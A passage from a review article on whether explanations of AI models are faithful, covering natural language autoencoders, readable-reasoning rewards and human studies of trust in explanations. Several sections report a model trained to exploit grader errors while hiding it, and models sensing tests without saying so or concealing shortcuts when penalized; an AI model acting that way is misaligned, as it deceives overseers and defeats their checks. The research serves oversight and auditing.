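| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 1.78 |

One example shows how a description can be both useful and false. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is right that the text gives someone's real name, but it supplies three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could easily use the description to pick the right continuation from ten, but could not learn the man's name from it.

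Choosing a continuation may require only the topic, so Lek and colleagues also tested pairs of near-identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge who had lent the book, then divided the probability it gave the right answer when shown the right description by the probability when shown the other sentence's description. Early in training, the typical ratio rose from about 2–3 to about 3–11. The descriptions therefore convey some specific facts, but they also contain many false claims.

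### Whether training increases false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, false claims and writing defects both increased as FVE improved. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of the two problems was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, respectively. Zhang and Turner found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

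The results may differ because Anthropic tested three Claude models, while the reruns used much smaller open models. The studies also used different judges and definitions of a false claim, and the reruns limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Anthropic released NLAs only for open models, and Lek and colleagues note that it did not release its evaluation code, so outsiders can't easily tell which difference matters. The evidence that false claims increase is fairly strong for small open models, since two groups independently found this increase.

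### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must give a single answer. Suppose the activations are equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly rules out up and down. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description therefore earns no reward, even though it halved the possibilities.

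In general, the lowest achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that could have led to the description z. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the original remains. The reconstructor uses the description to help separate the activations from the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "up" and "right", a description that rules out "up" now improves the estimate. The verbalizer's reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstructor's noise estimates, summed over levels from almost pure noise to almost none. In the example, the reward for the description is about log 2, or 0.69, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

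The table compares standard NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models.

| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% → 96.6% | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.2% → 96.2% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 96.0% → 95.4% | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

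Flow-NLA made the descriptions more accurate and better written with little loss of utility, although most of the claims in them were still unsupported. The new reward does not check claims against the source either, so Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. They also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

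### Support in the source is not faithfulness

A claim can be true of the source text without describing anything the model computed from it, and activations can contain conclusions that appear nowhere in the text. For example, the NLA mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it. A judge comparing the description with the prompt would have marked that claim as unsupported, yet it led the researchers to the faulty data. The rates that Lek and colleagues report therefore measure how far readers can trust a description as an account of the source text, and are only indirect evidence of how accurately it describes the model.

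Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes. AI agents that could question the model and read NLA descriptions identified the cause of the odd behavior without seeing the model's training data. In typical successes, the descriptions labeled the behavior as a known bias of the grading system. SAEs did not reliably help the agents. Some NLA descriptions therefore reveal true facts about a model that are not in its prompt.

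### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activations. In one of their examples, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. A false claim about the activation's purpose would score just as well if it led to the same reconstruction.

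They contrast this with tests that change the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to finish with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the evidence came from changing the model's activations and observing its output, and that the reconstruction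 score could not have provided it.

Šekrst and Geld also question the interpretation of one of Anthropic's main applications of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned testing. These references tended to decrease when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld argue that the same pattern would appear if the activations encoded only that a prompt looks artificial, so the experiment does not establish that the model believes it is being tested.

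One practical proposal is to separate the parts of a description that identify an activation from the parts that explain its role, then test the explanatory parts by editing them. If an edit does not change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score does not support the original claim. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can use the difference between the two versions to steer the model and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This is harder for hidden goals and deception, where researchers may not know what behavior to expect.

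### Telling a true account from a similar false one

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. If someone changes the verbalizer to swap "approve" and "refuse" everywhere, and changes the reconstructor to swap them back, every reconstruction stays the same, but people now read the opposite of what the description originally meant. The proof does not show how often trained NLAs produce misleading descriptions that score highly.

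To measure what readers can learn in practice, Denamganaï wrote short true accounts of conversations, using a language model, and altered one or two claims in each to create up to eight false versions. A judge then had to find the true account using only an NLA description. The accounts themselves might give away the answer, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of an unrelated conversation and calculated

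gain = (score − score with unrelated description) ÷ (1 − score with unrelated description)

A gain of 0% means the right description did not help, and 100% means it led to a perfect score. A language-model judge had a gain of 12% with descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those from the NLA for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge had a gain of 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from.

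Denamganaï also checked whether the descriptions contained codes that only their own reconstructor could read. For Qwen, the other NLA's reconstructor found the true accounts as well as Qwen's own did. For Gemma, its own reconstructor did 12 points better than the other, but it did worse when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. Such codes therefore do not explain why both NLAs did poorly.

A second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation alone. The target models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. In some cases, the model had chosen B without the hint and switched to D with it. In others, the model would have chosen D anyway. Both kinds of transcript show a hint followed by the answer it suggested, so only the run without the hint distinguishes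 them.

The activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out. Linear probes on the activations could partly distinguish the two cases, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 Qwen descriptions or 630 Gemma descriptions mentioned a hint, and no judge using them had a gain above 8%.

The experiments used two fairly small models. They also used one description per conversation or question, so they did not test Anthropic's advice to look for themes that recur across tokens. A description of a different token might have mentioned the hint.

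### Training the target model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the NLA. In this method, called RECAP, small linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover chosen facts, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. The model trains to minimize

language-modeling loss + w · prediction loss

where w sets the importance of the added task. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Auditors can then train a new probe and use it to check what an NLA description claims.

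On the small model Pythia-160M, new probes recovered the 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. The model's loss rose by 0.010, which was within the noise and is equivalent to giving the actual next token about 1% less probability. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20, equivalent to about 13–18% less probability.

The prose improved less than the probes. The share of chosen words that an NLA stated correctly rose from 6% to about 45%, so most were still wrong. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto then edited descriptions to insert false words while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still detected these edits with an AUC of 0.952, but did no better than chance without RECAP.

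RECAP helps only with facts chosen in advance and gave no advantage on other words. The effect also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors remain in place. A probe shows what the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the stored facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

### Rewards for readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can treat this text as an explanation, and developers can train the model to make it easier to read. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly to get correct final answers, often mixed languages in its reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

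reward = words in the intended language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded a model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. If that language were English, reasoning with 80 English words out of 100 would earn 0.8. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning more readable. In a separate test on a model with 7 billion parameters, math results stayed about the same and coding results fell slightly.

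This measures the model's loss of ability, but not any change in faithfulness. The reward counts words and does not check whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier experiments in which a model's answer often stayed the same after researchers cut off its reasoning or inserted errors into it. In other experiments, models followed a biased hint that their reasoning never mentioned. Both problems could occur even when the reasoning is written entirely in English.

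More recent work focuses on the content of the reasoning. Denamganaï cites results by Anwar and colleagues showing that further training can make a model's reasoning more useful for predicting its behavior. They also show that, under idealized assumptions, training can change how often a model reveals a belief without changing the belief itself. It therefore matters what training rewards or penalizes. Rewarding consistent language gives a model no particular reason to hide a shortcut, but penalizing it for mentioning one does. Google found this in October 2026, when it accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning.

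## Whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out

A reader who knows that an explanation is incomplete can allow for it, so omissions do the most harm when readers don't notice them. Experiments with people have tested whether readers notice faults, how much they trust what they read, and whether they make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Most experiments on whether readers notice faults have tested only faults in the model, not faults in the explanation.

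### Incomplete explanations and simplified ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the explanation itself. They built a music recommender that first searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and chose artists those listeners played. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of the artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs. They received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

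The explanations differed in soundness, meaning how truthful each part was, and in completeness, meaning how much of the system they described. To reduce soundness, the researchers explained a surrogate instead of the 100 trees, either a single tree trained to imitate them or, in the least sound version, a tree with only one question. To reduce completeness, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out a flowchart of the whole process. One group got explanations that were both sound and complete, one got a medium level of both, and the other two got explanations high on one property and low on the other.

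Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the four highest scores came from the group given sound and complete explanations, though nobody scored above 8.4. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores.

To test what participants noticed, the researchers asked them separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. Participants' answers to the two questions differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group that saw one-question trees even rated its explanations as slightly more accurate than complete, although the reverse was true.

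Simplification did reduce trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the one-question trees, and one of them complained that the explanations kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. People who saw sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more, even though they understood the system poorly. People may have noticed the simplification because the explanations were repetitive, while nothing similar revealed the omissions. But each group had only four or five people, so these differences could be due to chance.

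Readers also filled gaps with guesses. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One had read the list several times before asking whether the system considered lyrics.

### A faithful explanation that made mistakes harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) used explanations that left nothing out. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that predicted them. The explanation was the model's complete list of weights.

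The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers built the models and chose the apartments so that the predictions were the same in every condition. Any difference in participants' behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people assessed twelve apartments. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model's predictions for such apartments were much too high. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped. On the unusual apartments, they corrected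 the model's mistakes less than people who did not see the weights.

The second experiment gave the same results with prices scaled down to typical US levels. In the third, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the earlier disadvantage might have arisen because people who could predict the model's high price stuck too closely to it, or because the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

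In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction first, and some were warned that an apartment was unusual. As before, people who saw the weights caught fewer mistakes when they had no warning, but they did as well as the others when they were warned. This supports the distraction explanation, because the effect appeared even without the guessing step.

These experiments tested whether people could predict the model, whether they followed it and whether they caught its mistakes, but not whether they noticed what an explanation left out. They provide some support for short explanations, since a later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and also made less accurate price estimates.

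### Data scientists using standard tools

Even experts do not reliably notice what an explanation leaves out. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Some used SHAP, and the others used InterpretML to view a model that adds up one curve per feature, like the pneumonia model described earlier.

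The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions designed to reveal them. For 10% of the people with high incomes, they had replaced their age with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed. Three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, which can make each column look less important than it is. Only one noticed that three categories of worker were the same category under different names.

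Three people noticed that the researchers had divided weekly working hours into arbitrary bins. This is some evidence that people can notice binning, but the bins were in the model's input, so it doesn't show whether people would notice what is missing when an explanation uses bins and the model doesn't.

On average, each data scientist identified about 2.5 of the six issues tested, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They still rated how confident they were that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

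Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions than the other group, and they rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model favorably for deployment.

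For each kind of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what its scores meant. People who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings, as did people with more years of machine-learning experience. The survey measured what participants noticed, their trust and a hypothetical decision. The false explanations clearly affected only one measure of trust.

People can also neglect explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020), 54 people judged whether models were defective. They relied mainly on the models' predictions, even when they also had attributions, and so made little use of explanations to check the models. The data scientists who accepted strange charts were not using the charts as a check either.

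### Written explanations of right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how written explanations affect people who cannot check an answer themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, who were shown mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

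Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four were wrong. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full written reasoning
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning, written by another model
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, written afterwards by another model
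- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

The table gives the share of right answers that people accepted, the share of wrong answers they accepted, and the share of all their judgments that were correct. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
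| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning made people accept many more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, and it led to as many correct judgments as two-sided arguments did. Summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers. These figures do not fully support the paper's conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgment.

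Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown two-sided arguments. But each figure in that column comes from about 100 judgments, so the seven-point difference from showing the answer alone is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

The best format also depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, a much higher error rate than most users would tolerate. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with full reasoning and 66% with two-sided arguments. An overseer might still prefer two-sided arguments if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

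People also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The next table compares their judgments when they said yes and when they said no.

| Condition | Explanations rated helpful | Correct judgments if helpful | Correct judgments if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
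| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

According to Palod and colleagues, the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. The results for full reasoning fit this claim. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged less accurately than when they found it unhelpful. The difference in accuracy was tiny for summaries, and for both kinds of argument, people judged more accurately when they found the argument helpful.

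Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have served as a warning. A summary could remove that warning by tidying up the reasoning. This could explain why the share of correct judgments was lower with summaries, although this difference was also small.

The ratings are strong evidence that readers cannot recognize a faithful account. People most often said that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. But a different model wrote that argument from only the question and the answer, without any information about how R1 reached that answer. R1's own reasoning, which may not be fully faithful either, got the lowest rating.

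Accuracy also varied with whether people said they could solve the problem themselves. Among those who said they could not, 46.7% of judgments were correct with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided argument, and 56.7–58.9% with the other explanations. Among those who thought they could solve it with more time, accuracy was highest with two-sided arguments, at 64.0%, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate without any explanation, at 80.0%, and least accurate with two-sided arguments, at 61.5%. This last group was a small minority, so its figures are the least reliable.

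### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes/no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, with an explanation. A predictor then saw a similar case, differing in at most two features, and guessed the model's answer. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

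Five language models, not people, made the predictions. Each predicted once with the explanation and once without it. Like Denamganaï, Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11.0–36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8–10.8 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis.

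Mayne and colleagues call explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer "highly misleading". The share of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 12.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, and about 7% for the leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4%) and GPT-5.2 (7.7%).

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation sounded complete, but the second case showed that it had left out something that affected the decision.

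Mayne and colleagues replaced the models' explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Average gains were 28.0–33.2% with these substitutes and 30.2–35.9% with the models' own explanations. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from reasons that another model could supply without access to the first model's computation. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points are evidence that models can also report something specific to themselves.

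These results are compatible with those of Palod and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. If an explanation reveals that a model relies too heavily on age, it helps a reader predict the model's next answer, even if that answer is wrong. These results also do not show that people would benefit as much as the predictors did. The predictors read every explanation as instructed, while the participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* mostly relied on other information. The models also had no obvious reason to hide how they made these decisions.

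### Why omissions are hard to see

An explanation does not show readers what it leaves out. If a bank gives income and debt as its reasons for refusing a loan but omits a third, the applicant could discover the omission only from other information, such as the decision on a similar applicant. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people who saw explanations in isolation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. They also cite work by Kim and others, who found that visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Readers have few chances to find an inconsistency in a single short explanation.

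Readers may also mistake ease of reading for understanding. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that fluent language makes a model seem transparent. It adds that explanations often match what readers already believe, because developers train models to write coherent, helpful text and models tend to agree with their users. A doctor would recognize bad reasoning that a patient may find convincing because it uses medical terms. But even a doctor who finds the reasoning sound cannot tell from the text whether the model used it.

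*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) shows how designers can take advantage of readers' expectations. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake online reviews, then had a language model explain a classifier's decisions using the same cues, such as whether a review gave details of personal experience. In a comparison, 166 participants rated these explanations above highlighted words for understandability, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. The experiment did not test whether participants noticed what the explanations left out. They may have preferred the written explanations because these resembled their own reasoning, whether or not the classifier worked that way.

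*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, but warns that an explanation can be easy to use without being adequate. People who saw all the details at once were not consistently better at criticizing the data than people who saw summaries. People who could open the details step by step took in much more information but reported about as much mental effort as those who saw summaries. Letting readers expand a short explanation may therefore be better than choosing one length for everyone.

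### Formats these experiments did not test

The experiments cover some format constraints much better than others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features, Kulesza and colleagues varied how much a surrogate simplified the system, and several groups tested prose. None of the experiments compared explanations that allow only positive contributions with ones that also allow negative contributions, curves that can only rise or only fall with unrestricted ones, or on/off features with graded ones. None tested whether people notice the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

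The closest evidence on nonnegativity comes from comparing one-sided and two-sided arguments, since a one-sided argument also leaves out everything that counts against the answer. People accepted more wrong answers with one-sided arguments, but the opposing arguments came from another model and did not describe negative evidence that R1 had weighed. A direct test would use a model whose negative evidence the researchers already knew. They would show one group an explanation with only positive evidence and another group an explanation with both positive and negative evidence, then ask each group what could lower the model's score.

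## When a readable but unfaithful explanation misleads an overseer

Readers rarely notice what an explanation leaves out, so an overseer may act on one without knowing where it is wrong. Some researchers think an explanation that differs from its model can't be trusted. Others don't see the difference as a reason to reject the explanation, since scientists routinely explain the world using statements they know are false.

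### The case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computed, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. So any explanation simpler than its model must differ from it somewhere.

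Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. An overseer who can't tell when the explanation is wrong has reason to doubt it every time, and therefore to doubt the model too.

A surrogate could agree with a model more often and still mislead an overseer about how the model works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data Rudin has seen, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

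Rudin would use a readable model in the first place. One example has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three earlier offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system with more than 130 inputs.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations of a model's whole behavior. An explanation of one decision can be exactly true, as Sun and colleagues showed by running the model on altered cases. The argument about 90% agreement also assumes that the overseer does not know where the errors are. If a bank knew that all the errors concerned applicants with no credit history, it could rely on the explanations for everyone else.

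### Falsehoods that help people understand

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to this kind of criticism in 2022 by comparing explanations such as LIME's to idealized scientific models. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood that helps people understand something. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. Real gas particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Ignoring the interactions makes the law simple and shows that they don't matter under those conditions.

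As Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs*, Fleisher argues that LIME has similar virtues. It simplifies the model, picks out the features that made a difference, and concentrates on the pattern behind one decision. LIME's explanation may correctly identify high debt as the main reason for refusing an applicant, even though it wrongly implies that the neural network calculates a weighted sum of the applicant's details. On this view, Rudin's premise is true but does not imply that the explanation gives no real understanding.

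Sullivan accepts the comparison but objects that Fleisher considers only what these methods aim to do, not whether they succeed. Some idealizations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers. Nitrogen from farms traveled much farther in the model, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Later versions dropped the assumption.

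Users of the gas law also generally know where it fails, such as at high pressure, while few people who receive an explanation of a loan decision know where LIME fails.

### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan proposes judging an explanation method by its purpose, the kind of idealization it makes, whether it passes a test suited to that kind, and whether readers understand its purpose and limits. As a working assumption, Sullivan treats current methods as minimalist idealizations, which may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. Three possible tests follow from this. In the formulas, b is the black box and e is the explanation:

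- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features of a case and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** the probability that one of the other tests holds for an input is above a threshold t.

The map test compares only outputs, so a surrogate that uses race could pass it even if the model does not. The elimination test checks whether the decision stays the same without the features the explanation left out. The prob test relaxes either requirement. It may suit a developer looking for common faults, but an applicant wants the actual reason they were refused.

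The earlier loan applicant shows how elimination works. The explanation lists three reasons, a default and two small problems, and leaves out the other eighteen as if they were irrelevant. Without those eighteen, the applicant's points toward refusal would fall from 6 to 2.4.

Whether the list can legitimately leave out the eighteen problems depends on the bank's cutoff. If the bank refuses anyone with 2 points or more, the applicant would be refused with or without those problems, so the list passes. If the bank refuses at 3 points, the applicant would have been approved without them, so the list fails. The list, the scores and the R² of 0.85 are the same in both cases.

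Even the list that passes would be bad advice, because it correctly gives reasons that were enough for a refusal, but addressing them would not be enough for an approval. This is why Sullivan starts with the purpose of an explanation.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealizations. They fail the map test because the best method in an earlier comparison agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The evidence on elimination is indirect. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it, but other researchers had hidden a model's most important feature from both methods. The sufficiency test used for attributions comes close to testing elimination, but it tries only one removal, rather than every combination. Sullivan's conclusion is therefore a reasoned judgment that failure is likely, without an estimate of how often these methods fail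 in practice.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, can also mislead. Each one is true of the model, but the method must choose among many. If the purpose is advice, it should choose a change the person can make. In one test, Sun and colleagues left out features such as sex. Leaving them out suits advice but can hide bias, so a bank should not present the advice as its reason for refusing an applicant.

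Advice must also work outside the model. A model may approve an applicant if their income rises while their working hours and job stay the same, but the applicant may be unable to make that happen. Good advice requires knowing how the features affect one another in real life, and Sullivan notes that most methods for generating advice do not try to represent this.

### New conditions

An explanation that is accurate on familiar inputs may be wrong on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They simplified part of each network with common methods for making networks readable, then checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions as the original.

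In one task, the networks learned to complete sequences of nested brackets. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network had to find the most recent bracket that was still open, and the tests used cases where that bracket was at least ten positions back. The trained networks were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

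Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head that finds the open bracket. At each position, the head produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. The better they match, the more attention that position gets. The researchers tried three simplifications:

- Dimension reduction kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
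- Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention gave all the attention to the best match.

The network simplified to four dimensions made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but differed considerably on new ones, where the original was still nearly perfect. A version with eight dimensions failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original completed correctly. Simplifying the network by clustering also produced a worse match to the original on new patterns. An overseer who relied on either kind of simplification would underestimate what the original network could do.

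One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original network well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An overseer using it would overestimate the network's accuracy on deeper nesting.

The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. The networks learned from Java functions with up to three levels of brackets, and the researchers tested them on more deeply nested Java and on unfamiliar languages (JavaScript, PHP and Go). They reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and considered only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

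The gap was largest when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head, which seemed to copy earlier text, simplification reduced agreement to 75% on familiar code and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages. An overseer might notice that 75% is low, but would have had no such warning in the bracket task, where agreement on familiar patterns was nearly perfect.

Dimension reduction causes this problem because it keeps the directions that vary most in the data used to fit it. If a network's internal values have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, dropping the second direction loses only about 1% of the variance, but the network may still need that direction for new inputs. In the bracket networks, the simplified versions seemed to keep broad information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lose finer distinctions.

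Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues caution that an important feature can still account for little of the variance. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one head at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

### When the missing part is the important part

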